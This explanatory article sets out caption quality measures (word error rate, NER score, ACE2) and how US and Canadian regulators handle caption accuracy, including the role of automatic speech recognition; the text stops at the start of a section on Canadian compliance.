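# Caption quality standards and what they teach about acceptable error rates for AI

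## How captions are made and how their errors are counted

Captions, called subtitles in the United Kingdom, are on-screen text of speech and other meaningful sound, such as music, laughter or a doorbell. Live television in the United States and Europe has carried them since the early 1980s, and they now also appear on streamed video, lectures, online meetings and telephone calls. Some viewers can follow what people on the screen are saying only by reading captions, so regulators have had to decide how many errors a caption service may contain. Broadcasters, captioning companies and organisations of deaf people have disputed the answers for decades, and few services have such a long public record of argument about acceptable error rates. Software now writes many captions, and the record is also useful beyond captioning because the same question arises wherever artificial intelligence (AI)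 takes over work from trained people and still makes mistakes.

Many people who aren't deaf use captions. *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024) cites estimates that 14 percent of Americans have a hearing loss, while half of all Americans use captions regularly. If a caption reads "50 percent" when a minister says "15 percent", a hearing viewer notices the error, but a deaf viewer can't check the figure against the speech.

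Deaf and hard of hearing viewers also differ among themselves. For *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 216 regular caption users in the United States, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. About 57 percent combined the captions with whatever sound they could hear, and many of the others relied on the text alone. Nearly three quarters listed American Sign Language among their main means of communication. For people whose first language is a sign language, captions are in a second language.

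### Five ways to make a caption

A captioner working on a recorded programme can replay a mumbled line, look up the spelling of a name and choose where each caption sits on the screen. A colleague can then check the captions before viewers see them. Researchers treat these offline captions as close enough to perfect to judge other captions against. For example, Thompson and colleagues obtained checked offline captions for all their test clips, then had trained evaluators review and correct them again. The errors that remain in offline captions are mostly misheard words or wrong names that another reading would catch.

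Live captions appear while a programme, meeting or call is happening, with little or no time for correction. United States rules also recognise a middle case, the near-live programme, which a broadcaster records less than 24 hours before its first showing. There are four common ways to make live captions. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) directly compares three of them, using captions made in 2020 by two stenographers, two respeakers and two speech-recognition products for the same three ten-minute clips from a local news programme, a talk show and a videoconference.

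Stenographers use a machine on which they press several keys at once to produce a syllable, a word or a whole phrase. Training takes three to four years. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) notes that a good operator can exceed 200 words a minute. In the 2020 comparison, the stenographers made about five errors a minute. Fewer than a fifth were wrong words, and the rest were mostly small omissions, typically of a time or a place when people spoke too fast.

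Respeakers listen to the programme and repeat it, including punctuation, to speech-recognition software that turns their dictation into text. Broadcasters in Europe began using this method in 2001. Respeakers try to repeat every word, but fast speech, the need to dictate punctuation and viewers' limited reading speed push them to paraphrase, according to *Respeaking*, an explanation by GALMA, a Spanish research group on media accessibility. Errors therefore arise both when the respeaker leaves something out and when the software misrecognises the respeaker's words. Respoken captions contained about seven errors a minute in the 2020 comparison, and 38 percent of these were misrecognitions. Some misrecognitions are obvious nonsense, but others read fluently, such as "He never talks dirty" for "He never talks to Rudy" (Romero-Fresco and Martinez, *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*).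 Omissions become the main problem when speech is very fast. In eight clips from the British broadcaster Sky, half of them with speech above 210 words a minute, respeakers cut the text by 39 percent, and 82 percent of their errors came from bad cuts or paraphrases.

Local television stations have a cheaper option, the electronic newsroom technique, which shows the presenter's teleprompter script on screen as captions. The captions are nearly always right as long as the presenter keeps to the script, but unscripted interviews and unscripted breaking news get none. The current federal rules, published in eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, call for stations to fill such gaps with other on-screen text where technically feasible.

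Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns sound into text without a human captioner. It is much cheaper than the human methods. Romero-Fresco and colleagues report that by 2024 AI-Media, one of the largest captioning companies, supplied more automatic captions than human ones. In the 2020 comparison, the two ASR products made about 22 errors a minute, mainly punctuation errors and misheard words. The same research group found that ASR confused short words, missed changes of speaker and made mistakes with names. One product transcribed "since 1984" as "since 1980 for".

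Those counts are old. Romero-Fresco and Fresno later tested two newer engines, Ursa and Whisper, on speeches and interviews with good sound, and found them as accurate as human captioners and sometimes better. ASR systems still get many names wrong. *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025) tested four of them on Italian television programmes, and each got 10 to 15 percent of the named people, places and organisations wrong on average. In their 2026 study, Thompson and colleagues still found ASR captions with missing speaker labels, faulty punctuation and wrong descriptions of sounds. The characteristic fault of the captions that American channels had actually broadcast, most of them probably made by people, was instead that whole passages were missing.

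### Four qualities

A caption service can be free of one of these faults and full of another, so a single idea of "quality" is of limited use. In *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates television in the United States, required four separate qualities but set no numerical standard for any of them.

Accuracy is the match between the text and the sound, including who is speaking. If a reporter says that four people are missing and the caption reads "for people are missing", the caption is inaccurate. Synchronicity is how closely captions match the timing of the speech. It is poor when a joke appears on screen eight seconds after the studio audience laughs, during the next question. The FCC also includes reading speed here, since captions that disappear too quickly are hard to read even if they appear on time. Completeness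 is whether captions cover the whole programme or conversation. Captions that stop when the presenter interviews a witness are incomplete. Placement is where the text sits on the screen, and it is poor when a caption covers the score of a match or the name of the person talking.

Live broadcast captions commonly lag about eight seconds behind the speech. In Thompson and colleagues' broadcast clips, the delay averaged 8.5 seconds and was typically between 7 and 12. They took two seconds as typical for live automatic speech recognition (ASR). Captioners also have to trade delay against accuracy. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) describes British respeakers who work alone and correct mistakes after viewers have seen them, and French teams of three or four who correct them beforehand. The French captions are more accurate but lag further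 behind the speech, unless the broadcaster delays the picture as well.

### Word error rate

The most common measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). It compares the captions with an exact transcript and counts substitutions (S, a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an added word). The rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words spoken.

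WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N × 100

Romero-Fresco and Martinez illustrate word error rate (WER) with the question "Where is the whole wheat flour", which was transcribed as "Where is hole we eat flower". One word is missing ("the"), three are wrong ("hole", "we", "flower") and one is extra ("eat"). Five errors in a six-word question give a WER of 83 percent. Companies often quote word accuracy instead, which is 100 percent minus WER, or 17 percent here. WER can exceed 100 percent because there is no limit to the number of extra words a system may insert, as the University of Melbourne notes in its web guidance on automatic transcription.

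WER suits dictation because somebody has to fix every wrong word by hand, and each error takes about the same effort. Kafle and Huenerfauth take this argument from earlier work on speech recognition. Viewers of live captions don't correct the text, and they want to follow its meaning. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker give an example in which a speaker pads a remark with "well, you know", "I mean, yeah" and "isn't it, really", and the captioner leaves the padding out. The omissions count as 12 errors in 25 words, so word accuracy falls to 52 percent, although the viewer has lost none of the meaning. In their opposite example, a reporter says that the big question in Britain is "the US and whether it's about to slip into recession", and the caption omits "the US and". Only three words are missing, but a deaf viewer now believes that the British economy may be shrinking.

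### The NER score

Romero-Fresco and Martinez designed the NER score to treat those two cases differently. It counts edition errors (E), where the captioner leaves out or rewords something in a way that loses or changes information, and recognition errors (R), which are misheard or mistyped words. An evaluator compares the captions with the transcript, grades each error by its effect on the meaning, and subtracts the total from N, the number of words in the captions.

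NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

A serious error counts as 1, a standard error as 0.5 and a minor error as 0.25. The three grades come from viewers' remarks in user tests. One viewer said of errors that are easy to see through, "I'm deaf, not stupid." These are minor errors, such as the missing capital in "Simon brown". Another viewer, commenting on gibberish, joked that he had become bilingual, in "English and teletext". Gibberish is a standard error, such as "He's a buy you a bull asset" for "a valuable asset". A third viewer objected to errors that look like facts and called them "lies". These are serious errors, such as 50 percent for 15 percent.

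Evaluators grade omissions by the same logic. If a captioner drops "this morning" from "The blaze started this morning at the front of the house", the error is minor, because the rest still makes sense. If the whole sentence is missing, the error is standard. When a captioner drops only padding or repetition, the evaluator records a "correct edition" and deducts nothing. The scheme is lenient towards omissions. A lost ten-word sentence counts as ten errors under WER, but NER deducts only half a point for it, less than for one false digit.

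The pass mark is 98. According to Romero-Fresco and colleagues, it came from user tests in the DTV4ALL research project, and later studies with viewers in Canada and Poland confirmed it. Scores from 98 to 98.49 are rated acceptable, from 98.5 good, from 99 very good and above 99.5 excellent.

Suppose that two captioners each produce 100 words, and that each of their errors affects a single word.

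| | Captioner A | Captioner B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 serious, 2 standard, 2 minor | 8 minor |
| Wrong words | 5 | 8 |
| WER | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| NER deduction | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 |
| NER score | 97.5 | 98 |
| Result at a pass mark of 98 | Fails | Passes |

Captioner B gets more words wrong than Captioner A and passes. Whether that is the right result depends on what the captions are for. B's captions are better for someone who wants to know what happened, because a reader can correct the eight errors, while A's captions say something false. But someone who reads slowly or in a second language may find it exhausting to be interrupted by eight errors in 100 words.

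The denominator needs as much care as the weights. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker divide by the number of words in the captions, whereas the University of Melbourne's version of the formula divides by the number of words in the source. The two versions give the same score for verbatim captions but different scores when a captioner condenses. If 200 spoken words become 120 words of captions with deductions of 2.5, the score is 97.9 using the caption count and 98.75 using the source count, so the same text fails under the first version and passes under the second.

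### What 98 percent looks like on the screen

At 150 words a minute, a word accuracy of 98 percent means three wrong words every minute, or 90 in a half-hour programme. In American samples from 2021, Romero-Fresco and Fresno measured 155 words a minute for news, 171 for sport and 213 for talk shows. At the talk-show rate, 98 percent accuracy means more than four wrong words a minute.

An NER score of 98 is a different quantity, although the two look alike in a contract or press release. At 150 words a minute, it allows three points of deductions a minute, which equals twelve minor errors, six standard ones or three serious ones. One ASR news clip in the 2021 samples contained eight errors a minute and passed with a score of 98.3.

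Serious errors are rare in practice, and their number does not rise with the total. The 2020 comparison, which used an hour of captions for each method, found 307 errors by the stenographers, 438 by the respeakers and 1,295 in the ASR captions. Serious errors made up 4, 3 and 1 percent of these, so by these rounded figures each method produced about a dozen. The ASR captions did worse because they had about 300 standard errors, compared with roughly 55 for the stenographers and 90 for the respeakers, and many more minor ones. A rule that covered only false statements would barely have distinguished the three methods. The average NER score was above 98 for both human methods and 96.3 for ASR.

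### ACE2, a weighted score without an evaluator

Grading errors by meaning takes human judgement, which is slow. Kafle and Huenerfauth, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, designed Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE) so that a computer could weight the errors instead. ACE2 is its later version.

The program calculates two numbers for each error. The first measures how hard the correct word is to guess from the words around it. The day of a meeting, for example, is harder to guess than the word "dog" in a sentence about an animal barking at the mailman. This measure reflects research showing that deaf readers tend to build the meaning of a sentence from its key words. One eye-movement study found that their gaze rests on only about 30 percent of the words. The second number is the distance in meaning between the spoken word and the word on the screen, which the program takes from a statistical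 model of how people use words. The distance is short if "requested" is captioned as "request" and long if "college" is captioned as "launch". Kafle and Huenerfauth added the two numbers with weights of 0.65 for unpredictability and 0.35 for distance, which they fitted to 30 deaf and hard of hearing people's answers to comprehension questions about text with errors. A sentence's score then depends mostly on its worst error, with an adjustment for the number of errors and the length of the sentence.

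The paper's own example is a 20-word sentence about sending information to a recruiter. One faulty version turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", while another only drops small words such as "on", "we" and "of". Both have five errors and a WER of 25 percent, but the misleading version has an ACE score of 0.65 and the clumsy one 0.28, where lower is better.

ACE2 keeps the same two components but estimates the importance of words with a neural language model, which uses more of the context. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) notes that ACE2 was a tool for measuring ASR errors in meetings and classrooms; it was unclear whether it suited live television. Experiments are needed to show how well any of the three measures predicts what deaf and hard of hearing viewers think of captions.

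### What the scores leave out, and what they cost

None of the three formulas measures delay or placement, so captions that are word-perfect but twelve seconds late get a WER of 0 and an NER score of 100. The formulas measure completeness only within the evaluated sample, so an outage half an hour after the sample doesn't affect the score.

WER and ACE2 also ignore punctuation, speaker names and sound effects. Thompson and colleagues removed all of these from the text before calculating either measure, because choosing between reasonable captions for the same sound, such as "[rock music]" and a note naming the song, takes human judgement. A caption can therefore run a question and its answer together as though one person had spoken both, and still have a perfect WER.

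NER counts punctuation errors, but its treatment of speaker names depends on the version. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker leave speaker names, delay and reading speed out of the score, and the evaluator covers them in written comments. If the comments and the score conflict, the evaluator's overall conclusion prevails, so very accurate captions can still fail for being late. That safeguard is lost if a regulator or contract adopts only the score. The American version in the 2026 study includes speaker labels and sound descriptions in the score, so 98 is harder to reach than under the original rules.

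Every measure needs an exact transcript of the sample, which someone has to make and check. Software can then count the errors for WER with almost no further work. ACE2 is also automatic once a person has matched the captions to the transcript sentence by sentence. NER requires trained evaluators with access to the video. The University of Melbourne estimates that this work takes 10 to 15 times the length of the programme, which is at least five hours for a half-hour bulletin.

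Human graders also disagree about what counts as an error. In a two-year British project, different evaluators' scores differed by only 0.1 points. Romero-Fresco and colleagues still found that some evaluators regard live captions as a transcript of speech and forgive a missing comma, while others regard them as written language, which people may be reading in a second language, and deduct points for the omission. This difference matters for ASR because punctuation made up 44 percent of the errors in the automatic captions for the Sky clips, and excluding those errors raised the average score from 95.7 to 97.3.

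The same group has tried using a language model to grade captions. Their program, NER Buddy, learned from examples that human evaluators had scored, and on batches of 200 to 500 further examples its totals differed from the human ones by 0.05 to 0.25 points. It had no access to the picture, so when a teacher at a whiteboard said that she was not "a good drawer" and the caption had "a good draw", the program recorded a serious error. A person who could see the pen in her hand would have called it minor. The version they tested ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long overtaken, so the gap has probably narrowed. The team aimed to stay within 0.4 points of a human evaluator, but the captions in those final tests scored about 98.1, and at that level an error of 0.4 points is enough to turn a pass into a fail.

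## United States television has four quality duties and no number

The FCC's rules for American television require captions to be accurate, synchronous, complete and properly placed, but set no pass mark. The FCC therefore does not have to defend decisions that depend on a few tenths of a point. Its staff judge whether a company has met the four duties mainly from viewers' complaints. Advocates for deaf viewers asked for numerical standards in 2004 and again in 2019. The FCC took almost ten years to answer the first request, and it explained at length why it refused.

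### The market was supposed to look after quality

Until the 1990s television companies captioned programmes voluntarily, and the federal Department of Education was covering about 40 percent of all captioning costs. In 1996 Congress made captions compulsory by directing the FCC to ensure that new programmes were "fully accessible through the provision of closed captions". The FCC's first rules, in 1997, dealt only with quantity. Companies had until January 2006 to caption every new English-language programme and until January 2010 to caption every new Spanish one, apart from exempt programmes such as those on channels earning under $3 million a year.

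The FCC later said it had left out quality standards because it expected companies to want captions as good as their sound and pictures. Dissatisfied viewers could complain, cancel a subscription or stop buying the advertised products. The FCC also didn't want to monitor hours of television for wrong words while companies were still getting used to captioning. It promised to reconsider if the market failed to produce good captions.

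It did fail, and prices help explain why. Consumer organisations calculated that the inflation-adjusted hourly price of live captions fell by 70 to 85 percent between the mid-1990s and 2010. The National Center for Accessible Media at the public broadcaster WGBH, which makes captions itself, blamed price competition for what it called "pervasive" captioning problems. The company that buys captions doesn't depend on them, and a deaf viewer who dislikes the captions on a football match can't choose another captioner for it.

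In July 2004 five organisations led by Telecommunications for the Deaf, Inc. (TDI) petitioned the FCC for quality standards. Their examples of errors came from recorded programmes on major cable networks, where captioners had had time to check their work, and included "kept tracks" for "skeptics", "repaired" for "prepared" and "sack ri lj" for "sacrilege". The petitioners also wanted audits and a base fine of $8,000 for each violation, with every hour of programming below the compulsory amount counted as a separate violation. They suggested that the FCC treat a programme with too many errors as though it had no captions at all, so an hour of bad captions could have drawn the same fine as an hour with none.

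The FCC opened a rulemaking in 2005 and asked for comments on proposed error rates. For recorded programmes, WGBH's centre and the Alexander Graham Bell Association for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing proposed 100 percent accuracy, the company Caption Perfect proposed 99.9 percent, and three individual commenters proposed 99.8 percent. For live captions, the company Media Captioning Services proposed 98.5 percent. If accuracy means the share of correct words, a half-hour programme at 150 words a minute could contain nine errors at 99.8 percent and about 67 at 98.5 percent.

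Some commenters also wanted a limit on delay. A group from Oregon thought a good captioner should stay under six seconds, and the company Caption Colorado suggested an average of no more than five seconds and a maximum of seven for any word. The American broadcast clips that Thompson and colleagues tested in 2026 had an average delay of 8.5 seconds, which is longer than either proposal would allow.

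By 2014 the FCC had received more than 1,600 comments and letters. Its Disability Rights Office had received an average of 465 complaints a year about captions since 2009, more than about any other subject. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) and Time Warner thought that was few for the amount of captioned television. The FCC thought it was an undercount, since viewers had little reason to complain about quality when no rule covered it. In February 2014 the commissioners concluded that the market had not solved the problem and adopted the four duties.

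### What each duty requires

The standard behind all four duties is that captions should convey as much of a programme to someone who can't hear it as the soundtrack conveys to someone who can.

The accuracy duty is the most detailed. Captions must include every word in the order spoken, without synonyms or paraphrase. If a presenter says "David Cameron", the captioner may not write "the prime minister of the United Kingdom". Slang, deliberate bad grammar and any swearing that hearing viewers can hear must stay in. An "um" can go unless the viewer needs it to follow the scene. Captions must also have correct spelling, tense and numbers, and helpful punctuation. The FCC counts non-verbal information as part of accuracy too, including who is speaking, music, sound effects, laughter, and a tone of voice such as a whisper or a shout. If someone speaks a language that the captions don't cover,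 the captions should at least indicate this, so that viewers know why the text has stopped.

This definition of accuracy is stricter than the NER score's, which lets a captioner drop padding without losing points. The FCC reasons that viewers lose much of a dramatic or comic performance when they read a summary of it. But it accepts paraphrase in live programmes when the captioner would otherwise fall too far behind.

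For synchronicity, captions should appear when the speech begins and disappear roughly when it ends. They must also stay on screen long enough to read, but the FCC set no reading speed, because people read at different speeds.

The completeness duty requires captions to run from the first minute of a programme to the last. Viewers had described a two-hour film that lost its captions halfway through and an episode of *Friends* whose captions ended after a few minutes. Since 1997, distributors (broadcast stations, cable companies and satellite services) had been required to pass on intact any captions they received. The new duty also covers captions that were already incomplete when distributors received them.

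Placement requires that captions not cover faces, weather warnings, credits or other important text, or run off the edge of the screen. Viewers could not move captions that blocked something, and if they turned them off, they lost the dialogue.

### Recorded programmes and live ones

The captions on a recorded programme may contain only de minimis errors, a legal term for errors too small to matter. The FCC's one example is an occasional misspelling that doesn't interfere with understanding. The FCC set no error rate for the term. Its staff consider the type of failure and the reason for it, whether it happened once or continues, whether the programme still made sense, and how quickly the company acted to prevent a repeat. Two programmes with the same number of errors could therefore be judged differently.

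The FCC judges captions on live programmes case by case. Staff ask how understandable the programme was overall, whether the captions conveyed the equivalent of the soundtrack, and how far the errors kept viewers from following it. They also ask whether the distributor made its best efforts to get a certificate about caption quality from the programme's supplier. Two distributors with equally bad captions may therefore face different consequences if only one of them made that effort.

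The FCC also makes allowances for programmes that are harder to caption, such as fast sport and panel discussions where people talk over each other, and for sports graphics that leave little free space on the screen. This is fair to captioners, but it gives deaf viewers the weakest protection in the programmes that are hardest for them to follow.

There is also no maximum delay, but captioners should keep it as short as accuracy allows. At the end of a live programme, delay leaves a gap in the captions because the broadcaster cuts to an advertisement before the last ones arrive. The FCC suggested, but did not require, sending the sound to the captioner a few seconds early, adding a fade-out, or showing the leftover captions at the top of the screen during the advertisement.

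The FCC also applies the live test to near-live programmes, meaning those recorded less than 24 hours before broadcast. Consumer organisations wanted a programme to count as near-live only if it was recorded less than twice its own length before broadcast. A one-hour talk show recorded at five in the afternoon and shown at half past eleven would then have had to meet the stricter standard for recorded programmes. The FCC kept the 24-hour limit and asked for further comments.

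Companies also had a financial reason to use live methods on recorded programmes. Live captions cost about $125 an hour in 2014, while offline captions cost $375 to $500. The FCC expected companies to caption recorded programmes offline, but it let them use their "commercially reasonable judgment" about exceptions, for example when a producer delivers a programme late or wants to keep its ending secret. It considered the extra cost small compared with a drama budget of up to $3 million an hour.

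### The case against a number

The broadcasters' most practical objection was the cost of monitoring. NCTA, the cable industry's association, told the FCC that its members would need staff and equipment to watch captions on nearly two million channels across the country. DIRECTV wrote that it and DISH Network, its satellite competitor, couldn't check every channel in real time. The FCC accepted the point and called a strict numerical standard potentially more burdensome and less effective than its four duties. But the objection applies only to measuring all captions. A regulator can score a sample of programmes for far less money, and the 2014 order recommends that captioning companies audit samples of their own work.

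Broadcasters also argued that nobody agreed on how to count errors. The National Court Reporters Association, whose members include stenographers who write captions, had earlier asked for a "fair, objective standard". In January 2014 it reported that many organisations had tried to design metrics without reaching universal agreement. But disagreement about the best measure is not a reason to have none. Canada already required 95 percent accuracy for live English captions, and the FCC cited the Canadian standards as an example of rules built on similar components.

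A better objection is that some errors matter more than others. The FCC agreed with Global Translation, a company that translates English captions into Spanish, that some errors barely affect understanding while many others seriously impair it. Measures that weight errors by severity, such as the NER score, meet this objection, but they need trained evaluators, which raises the question of cost again.

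The NAB also warned that local stations facing large fines for imperfect captions might stop showing live programmes, including breaking news and emergency weather reports. Hubbard Broadcasting, which owns stations, suggested that films and repeats might replace charity telethons. The risk depended on how strict a limit the FCC set and how it treated stations that missed it. A lenient limit with a warning before any fine would have deterred few stations, and the FCC soon afterwards adopted warnings before fines for its four duties.

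The FCC rejected the claim by the film studios' association, NBC Telemundo and the NAB that standards would hold back speech recognition, which the groups expected to make captions cheaper. It replied that accessibility requirements had often encouraged invention, and gave the example of talking caller ID, which lets blind people know who is phoning.

In earlier comments, consumer organisations had urged the FCC to focus on whether viewers could understand a programme rather than on the number of errors, and the FCC made comprehension its main objective. But a month before the decision, they asked for "clear metrics" for completeness, accuracy, readability and synchronicity. The FCC refused, but promised to reconsider numerical standards if the four duties proved ineffective.

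### A percentage in the best practices

The 2014 order contains best practices for programmers (the companies that supply programmes) and for the captioning companies they hire. The FCC based the practices for captioning companies largely on a proposal from four such companies. These practices do involve numbers, because a captioning company that follows them should create metrics for all four qualities of live captions, set its own minimum standards, audit samples regularly and try to exceed the minimum.

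For accuracy the FCC even supplies a formula:

Accuracy = (words in the programme − errors) ÷ words in the programme × 100

In its example, a 7,000-word programme has 70 caption errors, which gives 6,930 ÷ 7,000, or 99 percent. At the 155 words a minute that Romero-Fresco and Fresno measured for American news, 7,000 words take about 45 minutes, so 99 percent means about three errors every two minutes. Wrong, misspelled and missing words all count as errors, as do misinformation and punctuation errors that impede comprehension. Every error has the same weight, as in the word error rate.

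The captioning companies wanted missing words to count against completeness, but the FCC counted them against accuracy. This greatly lowers the accuracy score of captions that are correct but full of gaps. If a captioner writes 4,900 of 7,000 words correctly and misses the rest, the words on the screen are 100 percent accurate, but the FCC's formula gives 70 percent.

The FCC did not choose the minimum, and the best practices do not require the minimum or the scores to be published. One company may choose 95 percent and another 99, and both can follow the best practices. Stations and networks may know these figures from their contracts, but viewers have no way to compare them.

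The best practices have legal weight because of the certificates. A programmer can certify that its captions meet the four duties, that it follows the best practices, or that it is exempt. Consumer organisations objected to the second option because they thought the only acceptable test was the quality of the captions that viewers received. The FCC answered that good practices should produce good captions and that it would review this prediction after a year. A company that chooses the second option certifies that it trains its captioners, sends them lists of names and checks their work, but it doesn't have to report how many errors its captions contain.

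### From a complaint to a penalty

The FCC does not routinely audit captions. It relies on viewers to report problems, which it considers the most practical way to monitor the industry. In 2016 it rewrote the complaint procedure because the first version had put all responsibility on distributors. A cable company receives programmes already captioned and can't correct a misheard name. Even if its contract with a network required good captions, the network could break the contract, compensate the cable company and leave the captions as they were. Programmers are now responsible for the captions they supply, and distributors for the equipment that carries them to the screen.

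A viewer has 60 days to complain, either to the distributor or to the FCC. The FCC forwards a complaint to the distributor and the programmer together once it has the channel, the television provider, the programme, the date and time, and a detailed description of the problem. The distributor investigates first. It must record the channel and look for faults, check its own equipment and, if necessary, check the viewer's set-top box. If the distributor is at fault, it has 30 days to correct the problem and reply.

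If the fault lies elsewhere, the distributor must certify that it has investigated properly, and responsibility passes to the programmer, which has another 30 days. If the programmer finds that its captions were in order when it sent them, the two companies must work together and report within a further 30 days, so a difficult case can take about three months. The viewer has already missed the bulletin, so a complaint can at most improve the captions on later ones.

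The FCC acts on a "pattern or trend" of complaints rather than penalising a company for one bad evening. A pattern may be a series of complaints over time or a large number within a short period, even if they concern different programmes. Several complaints about a single incident don't count. If the FCC finds a pattern, the company enters a three-step process called the compliance ladder.

| Step | Trigger | What follows |
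|---|---|---|
| 1 | The FCC notifies the company of a pattern or trend | The company has 30 days to describe what it has corrected |
| 2 | The FCC finds further evidence after that deadline | The company has 30 days to submit an action plan; it must also carry out spot checks and report the results 180 days later |
| 3 | The problems continue after the report | The FCC's Enforcement Bureau considers a formal warning, a fine or other measures |

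A company that uses all the time allowed can therefore go about eight months after the first notice without risking a fine. The FCC can skip the ladder if a problem is systemic or a violation is deliberate. The ladder applies only to caption quality, so a company that supplies no captions at all, or files a false certificate, can face enforcement directly.

A number would be most useful for the spot checks in the second step. The company has to measure its captions and report on them, but the FCC names no pass mark, so the company and the regulator have to argue about whether the result is good enough. The FCC also did not adopt the petitioners' base fine of $8,000, preferring to set penalties case by case based on the company's record of monitoring, the complaints, the frequency of errors and their effect on understanding.

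Relying on complaints also affects which errors are discovered. Viewers can report gibberish, long delays and missing captions because they can see them. But a deaf viewer can't tell from a fluent caption that a figure in it is false. This makes the most harmful type of error the least likely to be reported, unless a hearing person is also reading the captions.

### Speech recognition and the 2019 petition

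Local news had the most to gain of any television from cheap live captions. Since the late 1990s the FCC has barred stations affiliated with the four major networks in the 25 largest markets from meeting their live captioning duty with the electronic newsroom technique, which turns the teleprompter script into captions. Those markets contain about half of American households. Stations elsewhere could keep using the technique, and the FCC acknowledged in 2014 that roughly half of the 36 million deaf and hard of hearing Americans still lacked complete access to local news.

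Consumer organisations asked the FCC to end the exception. The broadcasters replied that live captions would cost a small or medium-sized station between $100,000 and $300,000 a year, and that 55 percent of stations would have to consider cuts to their news. They also pointed out that captions from a script have fewer errors and less delay than live captions by a human. That is true of the words in the script, but if a third of a bulletin consists of unscripted interviews, it can't score more than 67 percent under the FCC's formula.

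The FCC kept the exception and attached conditions. Stations must script their sport and weather as well as their news, train their staff and name a person responsible for compliance. A station that repeatedly breaks these conditions faces a similar ladder of enforcement, and the FCC can ultimately order it to stop using the technique and pay for live captions. Consumer organisations regarded the threat of cuts to news as speculative, but the FCC accepted incomplete captions rather than risk fewer bulletins.

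After the FCC asked for new comments in October 2010, an association of broadcast news directors replied that speech-recognition software was not yet accurate enough. By 2019 some stations were using it for local news, and viewers complained about the results. That July, TDI, the National Association of the Deaf, the Hearing Loss Association of America and other organisations filed a new petition. They asked the FCC to develop metrics for live captions that would apply equally to captions by people and by software, and to give guidance on the use of speech recognition in the meantime. Broadcasters again opposed metrics.

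The four duties were already technology-neutral, since the FCC had promised to judge complaints about live captions by the same test "whatever method is used", but the best practices were not. Under them, captioning companies should screen, train and supervise their captioners, and captioners should prepare for each programme, keep several telephone lines available and follow current events. Some of this applies to software, such as loading the names of players before a match, but much of it does not. A station that replaces a stenographer with ASR could follow every applicable practice without learning whether its captions had become better or worse. Scoring both sets of captions with a common metric would answer that question. The FCC has proposed numerical measures for captioned telephone calls.

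### Less paperwork in 2026

The FCC's latest order on television captions, from August 2026, concerns programmers' certificates. The 2016 rules required every programmer to register with the FCC and certify each year that its programmes met the caption rules or were exempt. This applied even to volunteers, such as gospel choirs and Cub Scouts, who make programmes for community channels, although nearly all those channels earn so little that they are exempt from captioning. The Alliance for Community Media, which represents the channels, asked for relief in 2016.

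The FCC has now decided that one certificate from the channel's administrator is enough. It applied the same principle to cable networks, so if a sports network certifies its whole schedule, the companies that supply individual matches don't have to file anything. If the administrator or network doesn't certify, each supplier is still responsible for its own filing.

The FCC estimates that about 290,000 programmers will each save half an hour a year, worth roughly $2.4 million in total. But none of them has ever filed one of these certificates, because the FCC has still not opened the website for filing them. For ten years distributors have instead had to use their best efforts to collect certificates from programmers, an obligation that will end when the new rules take effect. The parts of the order that create the exemptions are awaiting review by the White House budget office, with no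 date set.

Organisations of deaf and blind people had supported relief for community channels, but warned in 2017 of "unintended consequences for caption quality". The FCC replied that the change removes forms and leaves every duty to caption in place. The four quality duties are the same as in 2014, and the order has no metric for live captions or guidance on automatic speech recognition. Each network will still have to certify that its captions meet the quality duties or that it follows the best practices, but neither option requires an accuracy score.

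## Canada replaced a 95 percent rule with a weighted score of 98

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates broadcasting in Canada, set a numerical accuracy standard for captions, which the FCC refused to do. From September 2012, at least 95 percent of the words in live English captions had to be correct. Most of the programmes that broadcasters tested fell short, and deaf organisations came to agree with the broadcasters that the rule didn't work. In 2019 the CRTC replaced it with a minimum NER score of 98. French-language television kept a minimum of 85 percent throughout.

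### A number from the easiest programmes

In 2007 the CRTC told broadcasters to set up two working groups, one for English television and one for French, and to include deaf organisations and captioning companies. The English group worked for more than four years without agreeing on an accuracy rate for live captions. Its consumer members proposed a goal of 98 percent, reviewed every year. Broadcasters later offered 95 percent for Canadian news captioned by stenographers and 85 percent when it was captioned with speech recognition, but only as best practices.

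In *Quality standards for English-language closed captioning* (2012), the CRTC made the broadcasters' higher figure a licence condition for every live programme, including sport and panel discussions. Broadcasters had asked for a trial period first, and for exceptions when people talk very fast or all at once. The CRTC replied that they had had four years to collect evidence for such exceptions and hadn't produced enough. It also refused to set a lower rate for speech recognition, saying that two rates would create a "two-tier system" and might discourage improvement. Deaf organisations had asked for one standard whatever the method. The new standard covered every captioning method, but its figure came from stenographed news, which is among the easiest live television to caption, and it also applied to programmes such as hockey.

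To calculate compliance, a broadcaster made an exact transcript of the programme, counted every wrong, missing or added word as an error, and averaged the result over the whole programme. An accuracy of 95 percent meant a word error rate of 5 percent. In a half-hour bulletin of 4,500 words, the rule allowed 225 errors, so otherwise perfect captions could disappear for a minute and a half and still pass.

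Each broadcaster had to score two live programmes a month and report to the CRTC every two years on its efforts to improve. The average delay could not exceed six seconds. That limit is still in force and is shorter than the usual delay on American television. But the required monthly scores measure only accuracy, not delay.

The CRTC wrote that captions for recorded programmes must "target" 100 percent accuracy. It chose that word because under a strict 100 percent rule, a single misspelling would have put a station in breach of its licence.

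### One programme in five

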